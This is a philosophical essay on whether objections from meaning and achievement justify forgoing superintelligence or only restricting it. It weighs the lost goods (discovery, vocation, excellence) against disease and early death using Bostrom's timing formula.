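# Do Objections from Meaning and Achievement Justify Giving Up Superintelligence, or Only Limiting Its Role?

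## The objection and the choices open to those who accept it

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. Most of the argument over whether they should is about whether people could control such a system and whether it might kill them. The meaning-centred objection would stand even if engineers solved those problems. It holds that a safe and obedient superintelligence would still destroy much of what makes human lives meaningful or admirable, because it would take over the discoveries, work and excellence that people now strive for. Sigal Samuel asked in a Vox column whether even a perfectly aligned "AI god" would squeeze out human choice and so leave life without meaning.

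People who accept the objection can still disagree about what to do. They might want humanity to give up superintelligence forever, delay it, keep AI out of certain parts of life, or make humans more capable. Each option needs its own argument, beyond the claim that something precious is at stake.

### Conti's essay

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, made this objection in *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, a 2026 article in the magazine Compact. He argues that if AI companies achieve their stated aim of building a system that does most economically useful work better than people do, nobody will be able to stand out through skill and effort. He begins with a speech in which Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said communism would be bad even if it worked, because it would leave a flat world without heroes or great causes. Conti thinks this criticism applies more to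 the AI companies.

Until now the growth of a science has also produced scientists, but Conti expects fields to start growing without them: "Astrophysics without astrophysicists, history without historians". He considers this a loss because what people wanted from these fields was always partly a kind of person, someone devoted to a subject whom others could admire and imitate. He mentions a two-decade-old mathematical problem that ChatGPT solved while its user "took a nap". He also says that when he gave Claude some primary sources and a little prodding, it came close within minutes to the conclusions of an article he had been planning to write.

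The other loss is vocation, and the argument for it is tighter. Conti borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster the idea of states that are essentially by-products, which a person cannot get by aiming at them. A surgeon finds purpose in surgery because he believes he is healing the sick. If he operated only to feel purposeful, and did not care whether the surgery worked, he would not feel it. If anyone could get the same result or a better one by pressing a key, the surgeon could no longer believe that his work made a difference, and he would lose the purpose that depended on that belief. Only play would remain, and Conti writes that human beings "weren't made to have only hobbies".

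Conti's argument depends on machines being both better than human surgeons and available to all, which is roughly what superintelligence would bring. A critic might answer that most surgeons already have better colleagues and do not despair. But the best surgeons are scarce, so an average one still heals patients whom nobody else would have reached. Software that anyone can copy removes that scarcity, and a patient who then chooses the human surgeon is worse off.

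Conti's request is modest by comparison. He wants people "to pause frontier development imminently", but he doesn't say how long the pause should last or what should end it, and he does not propose a permanent ban. Yet his reasons don't obviously weaken with time. The surgeon's predicament would be the same in a hundred years, whereas a pause for safety can end when engineers show that a system is safe.

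### Meaning and achievement

In this debate, meaning is whatever makes a life worth caring about or admiring apart from how pleasant it is. The word covers both the feeling that one's life has a point and the actual worth or contribution of one's activities, if they have any, and a person can have the feeling without the worth or the worth without the feeling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he has no doubt that the jobs of the future will feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to those who do them. Lederman quotes this remark in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* as typical of the optimists, but it concerns only the feeling. Conti's surgeon wants to heal people, and if he only felt that he was healing them, he would have lost what he cared about without noticing.

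An achievement is a difficult result that someone reaches through their own competent effort rather than by luck. The user who napped while ChatGPT solved the problem did not achieve the solution. If nobody else did either, there is an achievement gap, meaning that a valuable result exists but no human achieved it. An achievement need not be useful or the first of its kind. A person who finishes a marathon has achieved something, even though thousands have done it before and a car would have been quicker. So better machines do not abolish all achievement. They threaten the kinds whose value depends on getting there first or on meeting a real need. In a post-instrumental world, where no human effort is needed to meet any important need, useful achievements would disappear, but people could still achieve things like finishing a marathon.

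### The argument in steps

Conti does not lay his case out as a proof. Extended to the strongest conclusion anyone might draw from it, it runs like this:

1. Superintelligence would remove certain goods from human life, among them discovery, needed work and the highest excellence.
2. Those goods matter greatly.
3. Nothing else in a world with superintelligence would replace them.
4. Forgoing superintelligence, that is, deciding never to build it, would protect them.
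5. The protection is worth what it costs in disease, early death and missed discovery.
6. No milder measure would protect them as well.
7. Therefore humanity should forgo superintelligence for ever.

Two published replies to Conti dispute the early premises. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, denies that machines will exhaust worthwhile endeavour. He argues that solving one problem reveals others that nobody could have formulated before, and that even if AI proved every theorem, mathematicians would still decide which questions matter and build the concepts that make the answers illuminating. That may be right about the AI of the next few years, although Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose its own conjectures and insightful definitions within that time, a prediction Klainerman calls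 irresponsible. Klainerman's argument is much weaker against premise 1, which is conditional. A system that beat the best humans at almost every cognitive task would also beat them at framing questions.

In *Everyone a Darcy*, the blogger barlowjon attacks the idea of vocation instead. Jane Austen's Mr Darcy has no profession, yet he looks after an estate, serves as a magistrate and courts a wife, and it would be odd to call any of this a hobby. Barlowjon adds that the violin has long been "solved", yet children still work hard to become violinists. The violinists are a good challenge to premise 3. Darcy is a weaker one, since much of his dignity comes from tenants who depend on him, and they would no longer depend on him if a machine managed the land better.

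Most of the dispute about what to do concerns premises 4, 5 and 6. A person can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

Premise 4 is less secure than it looks, because every loss that Conti reports from his own world came from systems well short of superintelligence. Klainerman reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and that a month later the company made a mass release of results that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said had "annihilated" his field. Giving up superintelligence while keeping current models would not restore that field. It would protect only what present AI has not yet reached, so an objector who wants more than that must ask for existing systems to be withdrawn or restricted.

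Premise 5 compares the goods with the stagnation cost, meaning the cures, longer lives and discoveries lost because nobody built superintelligence. Even people who share Conti's values disagree about how large that cost is and whether anyone may weigh it against meaning at all.

Premise 6 has a fault in its wording. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one could put protection and cost on a single scale, with full use of superintelligence as the zero point. Let forgoing protect goods worth 100 at a cost of 80, and let some partial restriction protect goods worth 70 at a cost of 20. The protection that forgoing gives is worth its cost, so premise 5 is true. The restriction protects less, so premise 6 is true. And the restriction is still the better choice, by 50 to 20. To reach the conclusion the objector must show that forgoing does best once costs come off, writing *P* for protection and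 *C* for cost:

*P*(forgoing) − *C*(forgoing) ≥ *P*(*x*) − *C*(*x*), for every other option *x*.

One way around this is to assume that the threatened goods have lexical priority over welfare, so that any gain in them outweighs every gain in health or length of life. Losses of health or years of life would then matter only to break ties, and the original wording could stand. This is a strong assumption, and few people live by it.

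### Five options

The choice has five parts, and the main writers on the subject spread themselves across them.

- Full use means building superintelligence and letting it do whatever it does best. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, does not campaign for this, but Lederman thinks a post-instrumental world could be better overall than ours even though its coming would be a real loss. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined such a world in *Deep Utopia*, has more recently tried to calculate what delay would cost people now alive. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of work, warns that automation elsewhere in life blocks achievement, and recommends that people seek their challenges in virtual worlds.
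- Restriction means using advanced AI while keeping it out of some domains or roles, or below some level of ability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a version of this, with powerful tools and no superintelligence.
- Enhancement means raising human abilities by biological or technical means. It is moderate if people stay near today's human range and radical if they go far beyond it, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends the moderate kind against the radical.
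- A pause is a delay that leaves the decision to build open. This is Conti's demand.
- Forgoing closes the decision: nobody builds superintelligence, now or later.

These choices overlap somewhat. A permanent ceiling on AI's abilities, set below superintelligence, both restricts AI and forgoes superintelligence. Klainerman wants powerful AI for science, medicine and industry, but no machine meant to surpass people in everything. If governments made that limit permanent, they would forgo superintelligence but keep a large share of the cures. How much stagnation would result from forgoing superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how capable the permitted tools are. Enhancement can be combined with any of the other four choices.

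### Who wants to give it up for ever?

Few people openly defend giving up superintelligence permanently. The best-known proposals for a halt would only pause development, mainly because of the danger. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, as Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* reports. The treaty set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone development until safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, recommend backing off "for the foreseeable future" in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities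 other than humans?*, on their book's website. The open letter's demand for public buy-in could also accommodate the meaning-centred objection, since a public that agreed with Conti could withhold its consent indefinitely.

Bill McKibben, better known for his books on climate change, comes closest to arguing for giving up superintelligence permanently for the sake of meaning. In *Enough* (2003), he opposed genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology together, warning that crossing the threshold they open would risk "the loss of all meaning". The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, quotes his refrain: "Enough intelligence. Enough capability. Enough." *Enough Already*, a hostile review in Reason, reports that he admitted genetic medicine might one day cure cancers and lengthen life. But he did not see a very long life as purely a gain. "Without mortality,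 no time," he wrote, and without time there is no right season for anything. Someone who believes that will find premise 5 much easier to accept than most people do.

It is less clear whether McKibben meant "enough" to last forever. "Once and for all" is the reviewer's phrase. McKibben left the matter to democratic politics, where a later majority can change its mind, and two of his precedents were eventually reversed. Ming China burned its great fleet and made it a capital crime to build a ship with more than two masts, and Tokugawa Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries. Reason objects that despots imposed these bans on their subjects, and that his third example, the Amish, shows that people can refuse a technology for themselves without forbidding it to anyone else. The point about despots is fair. The point about the Amish holds for many technologies but not for the losses Conti has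 in mind, because a physicist who gives up AI still lives in a world where AI has already made the discovery.

McKibben's fears in *Enough* already extended to AI, and he returned to the subject in 2019 with *Falter*. In an interview about the book, *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he set aside the disaster scenarios, which might or might not be true, and told Scientific American that even AI that works as intended would lead to "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning in the world". The same year, he said in Sierra's interview *Bill McKibben Talks About “Falter”* that preserving humanity and the human experience should be "the single non-negotiable priority". That is very close to lexical priority, and it is an objection from meaning alone. In those interviews, though, he asked for public debate, a movement and regulation.

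By 2023 McKibben was asking for more. In *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient--Even Lovely*, he wrote that humans are "good enough" and that people should try to shut the technology down before it does deep damage. He accepted that some patients might die because ordinary science took a generation or two longer to work out the structures of proteins. But he justified accepting those deaths by the risk of extinction, so his argument no longer rested on meaning alone. The measure available to him was an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

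The marathon, his best image in that essay, also counts against forgoing superintelligence. He says that if the point were to cover the distance quickly, a runner could just drive a car, and that artificial strength or endurance would spoil the race in the same way. He is right, but runners protect the marathon with rules about what competitors may do in it, and have never needed to rid the world of cars.

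## What superintelligence would take away, and what each loss requires

Race officials can protect the marathon from cars because the harm would come from a runner using one, not from a car parked beside the course. Whether people could protect science or medicine from superintelligence in the same way depends on what causes the harm. It might be that somebody uses the machine for the task, that anyone could use it, or merely that it exists. The harm might also come from the problem being solved at all, in which case a human solver would do the same harm and the objection has little to do with AI.

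### Achievement, and the gaps machines leave

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless in itself, like standing on top of Mount Everest. The process must be difficult, so someone who takes a helicopter to the summit has achieved nothing. Difficulty depends on the person, and tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with one arm. The process must also be competent, which rules out people who have no real idea what they are doing. Luck is allowed, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement even though chance played a large part in it.

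Bradford thinks achievements are good because they exercise two capacities central to being human: the will, which difficulty calls on, and reason, which competence calls on. A valuable product adds to an achievement's value, but *The Value of Achievements* (Bradford 2012) argues that even a cure for cancer does not account for the whole value of the achievement that produced it.

Bradford mentions people who bake their own bread when they could easily get better bread elsewhere. Their baking is as difficult as ever, and they have lost only the additional value of supplying bread that someone would otherwise go without.

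John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm see a bigger threat, at least to paid work. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out their argument. How much a worker has achieved depends on the value of the output, how far the worker caused it, how much effort and commitment it took, and how voluntary the work was. Automation tends to lower all of these except voluntariness. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm still fetches the goods, but he does less of the thinking and deserves less of the credit. An achievement gap can therefore open even when workers keep their jobs, particularly if they now take orders from a machine instead of directing it.

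Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther focus on the striving that comes before achievement. They argue that if machines did all the work, people could no longer rationally intend to bring about valuable results through their work, and they call this a "striving gap". It makes no sense to set out to produce a result that will arrive anyway, though a person can still wish for it. Scripter (2026) reports in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that Rüther has since widened the idea to "meaningfulness gaps", because a worker who loses a task may lose other kinds of meaning along with the achievement.

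Scripter doubts that the gaps amount to an overall loss. He says automation may well prevent some achievements, but Danaher and Nyholm's argument requires that it prevent more than it makes possible, and they have not shown this. New tasks may bring achievements more valuable than the old ones. He thinks workers who end up obeying an algorithm have lost autonomy, and that it is a mistake to describe this as a loss of achievement.

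This objection is good against sweeping claims about the AI that workplaces use now, but much weaker against superintelligence. A new task offers the kind of achievement Danaher and Nyholm have in mind only if a human contribution makes some difference, and a system that beats people at nearly every cognitive task would beat them at most of the new ones too.

### Being first

Lederman describes worthwhile discoveries as a scarce resource, since nobody can be the first to see a territory that someone else has already seen. His example is Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and despaired at having got there "without the reward of priority". Both men made an extremely difficult journey that nobody needed them to make, but Scott lost priority to Amundsen, who had used skis and dogsleds rather than any machine.

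People lose the chance to be first when somebody else gets there before them. If nobody set a superintelligence to work on a problem, a human would solve it first, and everyone else would still lose that chance. Amundsen took one such chance from others by reaching the South Pole, whereas a superintelligence could take nearly all of them from every human, and that further loss would come from using the machine.

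Lederman no longer thinks that the end of human discovery would be an irreparable loss. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because Fleming, unlike the alien, relieved a great deal of human suffering. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including practical benefits, the discoverer's joy, and the understanding itself.

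The example works partly because the alien never told anyone. Suppose instead that a hospital in Paris had been treating patients with penicillin since 1920. Fleming's work in 1928 would have been just as clever, but it would have saved hardly anyone. This version supports Lederman's view that consequences matter more than priority. But it also removes most of the comfort the original example offered, because a superintelligence that people used would be far more like the hospital than the alien.

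### Being needed

Lederman sees this and treats service differently from discovery. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks it is good in itself and improves the life of the person who does it. In a post-instrumental world, no such work would be left to do.

Service can end because the need for it disappears. When a vaccine wipes out a disease, the doctors who treated it lose that way of being useful, whether a human or an AI invented the vaccine. Hardly anyone would count this against the vaccine. Service can also end while the need continues, because a machine meets it better. In that case, a restriction would restore the service. If hospitals could not use the machine, the surgeon's patients would need him again, but they would get worse surgery. A surgeon who wants the rule for his own sake wants other people to keep needing him,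 which Lederman calls a kind of narcissism.

Some needs can be met only by a human being. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects a great many of these, and in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, he predicted "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time". People care that Taylor Swift is a woman singing about her own life, he said, and a country adopting AI will want human advisers who listen to its worries, whether or not an AI would do that better. Lederman makes a similar point about families. Bostrom imagines a robot so patient that a parent who sometimes snaps would be selfish not to hand over the child. Lederman replies that in small matters of care, the value of helping one another may matter more than the fact that a robot would do it better.

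Both are probably right about singers and parents, but a cancer patient mostly wants the cancer gone. Much of Cowen's surfeit also comes from rebuilding institutions around AI, gathering data for it and running experiments, and he treats this as a long transition.

### Being among the best

The satisfaction of being the best seems the most likely thing for a machine to destroy merely by existing. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, three years after losing a match to Google's AlphaGo. "Even if I become the number one," he said, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated." Lederman quotes this with sympathy but misidentifies the program as AlphaZero. Lee Yoon-seo (2026) recalls in *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* that Lee Sedol also scored the only human victory against it. He could have gone on winning human titles, but he could no longer be the strongest player of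 any kind, and no rule about who may use a program would have changed that.

Other players have had ten years to draw the same conclusion, and the best of them have not. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has spent years at the top of the game even though Go programs are stronger than he is. Lee Bok-jin's *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 Shin resigned after 245 moves in the first of three games against KataGo, a Go program. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human series win, but such a result depends on the terms of the match, such as handicaps and time limits, and does not mean that people have caught up.

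Human Go also seems to have improved. *AI's Advance After AlphaGo* (Jang Min-kwon, 2026) reports that Lee compared the difference in skill between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people's abilities rise quickly the more they understand and learn from AI. In a lecture that summer, he said AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players make better use of it (*Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match*, Seoul Shinmun, 2026). These are one retired champion's judgements, not measurements. But he had as much reason as anyone to say that machines had ruined the game, and his account is hard to reconcile with Conti's prediction that nobody will be able to stand out through skill and effort.

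Lederman says only that chess "has never been more popular", more than twenty years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue. He gives no figures, and a boom among amateurs would be weak evidence about whether champions still find their titles worth having. In the comments under his essay, a reader named Jason Polak objected that computers have made the world championship duller because so much of it now depends on technical preparation. He said this is why some people have taken up Fischer random chess, in which the players shuffle the back-row pieces before they start.

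Polak's complaint is about players using programs. Tournament rules stop players from consulting a program during a game, but they can still study with one at home, so programs have changed how players search for good moves even in games where consulting them is banned. Lee may have lost something of this kind too. In *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, Yeon Ji-an (2026) attributes much of Lee's decision to retire to how AI had changed what it meant to be a professional, and quotes him on the technical development of the game and on setting a path for it. A player who hoped to show others how Go should be played loses more to AI than first place in a ranking.

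Chess and Go therefore count against the claim that a superhuman machine ruins excellence simply by existing, but both games already restrict the use of machines during play, and people watch them to see other people play. Polak pointed out that people watch the high jump for the same reason, but that the public wants the finished product from most intellectual work. Lederman answered that people might come to value intellectual work differently. They may, but if machines are better at mathematics, the best human mathematician would by then be more like an athlete than like a mathematician today.

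### A reason to make the effort

A striving gap can arise even if nobody uses the machine. Conti's surgeon loses his purpose once he knows that someone could press a key and get a better result, even if nobody does. The cause is the machine's availability. If it exists but neither he nor his patients can reach it, he has as much reason to operate as before.

People do sometimes make an effort when an easier way is available, and the philosopher Bernard Suits built a theory of games on this. In *The Grasshopper* he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she uses clubs because she can't play golf without accepting the less efficient means. Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", since the definition also covers learning a piece on the piano and skiing the last stretch to the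 South Pole. He thinks such projects could become the main source of purpose in a post-instrumental world. Bradford's theory gives him some support. She observes that people choose difficult hobbies when nothing obliges them to, which suggests that they find difficulty worthwhile for its own sake.

Conti answers in Compact that a hobby cannot replace a vocation, because a vocation depends on the belief that one's work makes a difference. A golfer does not have to believe that the ball needs to be in the hole. In religious terms, Conti says, God called you to the work because your work there was necessary.

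Suits himself gave this worry a surprisingly large place in *The Grasshopper*. The book ends with a Utopia in which machines provide everything and people play their ancestors' trades as games, building houses by hand and doing science for the challenge. In a passage Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the Utopians decide that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They delude themselves into believing that houses made by people are more valuable than those made by computers, persuade others of it, and pass a law against the computers. In time everyone comes to think that carpentry and science are vitally necessary.

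Someone who wants to restrict AI for the sake of vocation could say that the Utopians are no longer deluded once the law is in force, because people need carpenters if nobody may live in a machine-built house. That need is real, but the Utopians created it. They are keeping an unnecessary obstacle so that they have something to overcome, which is close to a game by Suits's definition. But Suits's players volunteer. Even if a carpenter is happy to build by hand, the family waiting for the house may never have agreed to the restriction.

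There is also some disagreement about how much this kind of effort is worth. In the argument Scripter quotes, Danaher and Nyholm treat it as a loss when automation redirects workers' effort in arbitrary ways, and a ban on the better tool might also redirect effort arbitrarily. Bradford's example of home bakers suggests that chosen difficulty can be valuable without being useful. The two views are compatible if finding a cure the hard way has the value of a difficult achievement, like a great climb, but loses part of the value of saving people.

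Artificial projects can replace the effort and the skill, but not the belief that somebody needs the result. How much that matters probably varies from person to person. Polak thought it hopeless to expect games to sustain most people. Lederman replied that academics like himself are more attached to their work than most people. Another reader, four years into retirement, said he goes to the cinema, plays video games, looks for no meaning in his life and is happy. Lederman admits his own argument does little for him: "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it." Scripter thinks this predicament is common, because people who have built their lives around one source of meaning cannot simply switch to another, even a better one.

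### Taking part in a shared project

Lederman most dreads a future whose great projects people like him can't follow. He shares the fear of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches." Lederman says he is no star and works in "a little backwater of human thought", but today he understands enough of what the stars are doing to feel part of a joint effort to extend knowledge and improve the world.

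A superintelligence would make a field like physics harder to follow only if people used it to advance the field faster, or in stranger ways, than humans can absorb. Good explanations would help. A system able to make discoveries might also be an excellent teacher, and Lederman thinks some truths are good to understand even for people who weren't the first to discover them. But following a project is not the same as taking part in it. For people to still have something to contribute, those in the field would also have to limit what the machine does there.

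### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Loss | What causes it | Would a human solution cause it too? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first to discover | Someone else solves the problem | Yes, for everyone except the solver | Restriction keeps a place open for some human, but only until one takes it |
| Meeting other people's real needs | The need disappears, or a better machine is available to meet it | Yes, if the solution ends the need | Restriction, where the need remains; nothing, where a cure has ended it |
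| Being among the best | A stronger machine exists | No, since the best would still be human | Forgoing, or being content to be among the best humans |
| Having a reason to make the effort | A better machine is available for the task | Only if the solution leaves nothing more to do | Restriction that puts the machine out of reach; for some people, artificial projects |
| Taking part in shared projects one can understand | People use AI to take the work beyond human understanding or contribution | Not usually, unless the solvers were radically enhanced | Restriction on what AI does in the field, and good explanations |

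Only one row lists a loss that requires forgoing superintelligence, and chess and Go suggest that many of the people it affects can live with it. Forgoing superintelligence would also prevent the losses that come from its availability and use, but a restriction would be enough for those if it held. An objector who wants to forgo superintelligence because of those losses has to argue that a restriction would not hold, which is a claim about enforcement and temptation rather than meaning.

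A voluntary code under which surgeons declined to use the machine would not restore a surgeon's purpose, because the machine would still be available. The restriction would also have to bind his patients.

### One cancer, cured three ways

If 1,000 researchers are working on a cancer and a team of 20 finds the cure, the other 980 lose the chance to be first. All 1,000, along with the doctors who treated the disease, are no longer needed for that work. Yet nobody would give up the cure to prevent these losses.

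Now suppose an AI finds the cure instead. All 1,000 researchers lose the chance to be first, and the same need disappears. It is fairer to compare this with the human cure than with a world where the cancer is still uncured, because some of these losses would follow from any cure. The additional loss is then the achievement of the 20, along with whatever part the rest of the field played in their success. That is a real loss on Bradford's view, since the cure was never the whole value of the achievement, but it is much smaller than the loss Conti describes.

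Considering only one cancer makes the comparison look too easy, though. After a human cure, the 1,000 researchers can move to another disease, where patients still need them. After an AI cure, they can also move, but the same system is available to work on that disease and the ones after it. The objection is therefore stronger when applied to the whole series of problems than to any one of them. A restriction could in principle leave some diseases to human researchers, but somebody would then have to decide which patients should wait for a cure.

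In the third case the 20 are enhanced. Human beings have found the cure, so there is no achievement gap, provided the work was difficult for them. If enhancement had made it as easy as tying a shoelace, the cure itself would count for little as an achievement on Bradford's account, even if everyone else had found it impossible. The 980, if they are not enhanced, are hardly better off than they were with the AI. They were not first, and if the enhanced team can do the same for every other disease, the 980 have no more reason to try than they had before and may not even understand the results.

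## The cost in disease and early death

A rule that reserved one disease for human researchers would make patients with that disease wait longer for a cure. If humanity gave up superintelligence altogether, everyone would be in those patients' position, because even people who escape every disease grow old and die. Anyone who wants to forgo superintelligence for the sake of meaning has to believe that meaning justifies the additional disease and early death, and so needs some idea of how much there would be.

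### Bostrom's calculation

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. For this reason, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks humanity is more like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation than someone playing Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if he refuses, the disease will kill him.

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, people now alive would live another 40 years on average. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result. He supposes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. If the risk stays constant, average remaining lifespan is one divided by the yearly risk, or about 1,400 years.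 People would still die, mostly from accidents and violence, at a rate of about 16,000 a day in a population of eight billion.

He then asks how much risk of extinction these longer lives would justify. People now alive can expect more from building superintelligence immediately than from never building it if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Here *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The quality weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ represent how good a year of life is now and after a successful launch. Never building gives each person *q*₀/*m*₀, the expected number of years multiplied by how good each one is. Building gives (1 − *x*) · *q*₁/*m*₁, and the formula is the condition for this second amount to be larger. If a year is equally good before and after,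 building still gives more when *x* is as high as 97%.

The calculation includes only people now alive. Bostrom leaves people who might be born later for future work, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Putting meaning into the formula

Bostrom wrote the formula to weigh longer lives against extinction, and he expects life after superintelligence to be much better than life now. He doesn't use it to test the meaning-centred objection, but it can be used that way if *x* is zero, so that superintelligence is certainly safe, and *q*₁ can fall below *q*₀. In his analogy, the patient would be certain to survive the operation but would never do useful work again.

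Forgoing superintelligence is then better only if *q*₁/*q*₀ is less than *m*₁/*m*₀, which is 40/1,400, or about 3%. A year of life with superintelligence would have to be worth less than ten and a half days of life now. Health economists often measure quality weights by asking people how much time they would give up to be free of some condition. By that measure, someone whose ratio is below this threshold would rather have fifteen weeks of ordinary life than ten years in a post-instrumental world.

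Hardly anyone who worries about meaning claims a loss of that size. Suits's Utopians, left with nothing but games, come close. Conti thinks people need more than hobbies, but that doesn't mean a life of hobbies is worth almost nothing. Lederman thinks the post-instrumental world could be better overall than ours. If life there had no value, or were worse than death, no number of years would make up for it. Bostrom rules this out by making both weights positive, and the objection from meaning doesn't depend on life there being that bad.

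He also considers a much more modest case, in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, perhaps because nobody finds a way to stop the underlying processes of ageing. The threshold is then 40/60, or two thirds, so forgoing superintelligence is better if having it would lower the quality of life by more than a third. A reasonable person could believe in a loss of that size. Suppose that work and discovery make up half of what is good in a scientist's year, and that superintelligence takes all of it away. Forgoing it is then better for her if nothing else changes. But *q*₁ also includes every other change to her quality of life. If better health and less drudgery made the other half of her year a third better, she would break even.

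The 3% threshold also assumes that a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom considers people who value a good thing less simply because it comes later, using yearly discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%. At a discount rate of *ρ*, a life is worth *q*/(*m* + *ρ*), and the break-even point becomes (*m*₁ + *ρ*)/(*m*₀ + *ρ*).

| Yearly discount rate | Forgoing wins if a later year is worth less than this share of a year now (1,400 years of life) | The same (60 years of life) |
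|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 39% | 79% |
| 3% | 56% | 85% |
| 5% | 68% | 89% |

At a discount rate of 3%, someone who thinks superintelligence would halve the value of a year should forgo it even for a 1,400-year life. Discounting is the easiest way to rescue the objection, but it fits poorly with the objector's own concerns. A year of life a century from now would count for only about a twentieth as much as the coming year, and someone who laments the end of great works and lasting contributions to knowledge presumably cares about the distant future more than that. It is also debatable whether such a preference is rational when the chance of dying before the later year is counted separately, as it is here.

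### Achievement as a good of the whole life

So far the calculation has treated meaning as something that adds up year by year, like freedom from pain. This fits the case of a surgeon whom nobody needs, who loses something in each year that she would have gone on operating. It fits discoveries less well. The mathematician Évariste Galois died at 20, and he would not have achieved four times as much by living to 80 if he had proved nothing more.

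Suppose instead that achievement counts once for a whole life, that it is worth *A* good years, and that superintelligence takes it away. A person then has the equivalent of 40 + *A* good years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so giving up superintelligence is better only if *A* is more than 1,360. In the modest case, *A* has to be more than 20.

At the break-even point, the total loss is 20 years on either view, a third of 60. The losses differ between the two views when the length of life changes. Someone who thinks that meaning provides a fifth of the value of every year would lose 12 years' worth of good in the modest case and 280 in the long one, both less than the years gained. Someone who counts the lost chance of real achievement as a single loss of 25 years should forgo superintelligence in the modest case and build it in the long one.

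People sometimes make choices that imply a large *A*. In the *Iliad*, Achilles stays at Troy to win lasting fame when he could go home and live to be old. But Bostrom's 40 years are an average over everyone alive, so *A* has to be an average too. Most people never make a discovery, and many of the things they do achieve, such as learning an instrument or bringing up children, would survive superintelligence. Older people have also had much of their *A* already, since a surgeon of 70 cannot lose her past career. An average of 20 years is high but not absurd for the part of *A* that is still to come and that superintelligence would remove, while an average of 1,360 years is very hard to believe.

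An objector might answer that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics studies, on which the value of a life grows with the number of good years raised to the power 0.74. *A* would then have to be worth about thirteen times as much as the 40 years a person has left, instead of thirty-four times. For meaning that accumulates year by year, the curve makes no difference when superintelligence is certainly safe, because more good years are still better.

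Meaning is probably some of each. In the modest case, if every year became a tenth worse, the 60 years would be worth 54, and forgoing superintelligence would be better if *A* were more than 14.

### Who counts, and who has agreed

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper alarming. Much of his anger is about accepting a high risk that everyone dies, and that part of the criticism does not apply when *x* is zero. But he also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks readers will conclude that companies ought to hurry, while Bostrom can always answer that he only worked out what follows from one point of view. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse that point of view all things considered, but thinks it worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics.

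Leaving out future people affects the result a great deal, even without any risk of extinction. Suppose the Earth has room for a fixed number of people. Over 1,400 years, each place could go to one person who lives for the whole period or to about seventeen people living about 80 years each, with the same total number of years lived. Someone who adds up the good in all lives, no matter whose they are, would see no gain from longer lives alone, so any overall fall in the quality of a year would favour forgoing superintelligence. The fixed number is a strong assumption, since a superintelligence might make room for many more people. If long lives did not reduce the number of births, every new person would gain from them as much as people now alive. Still, the 3% threshold depends as much on Bostrom's choice of whom to count as on the 1,400 years.

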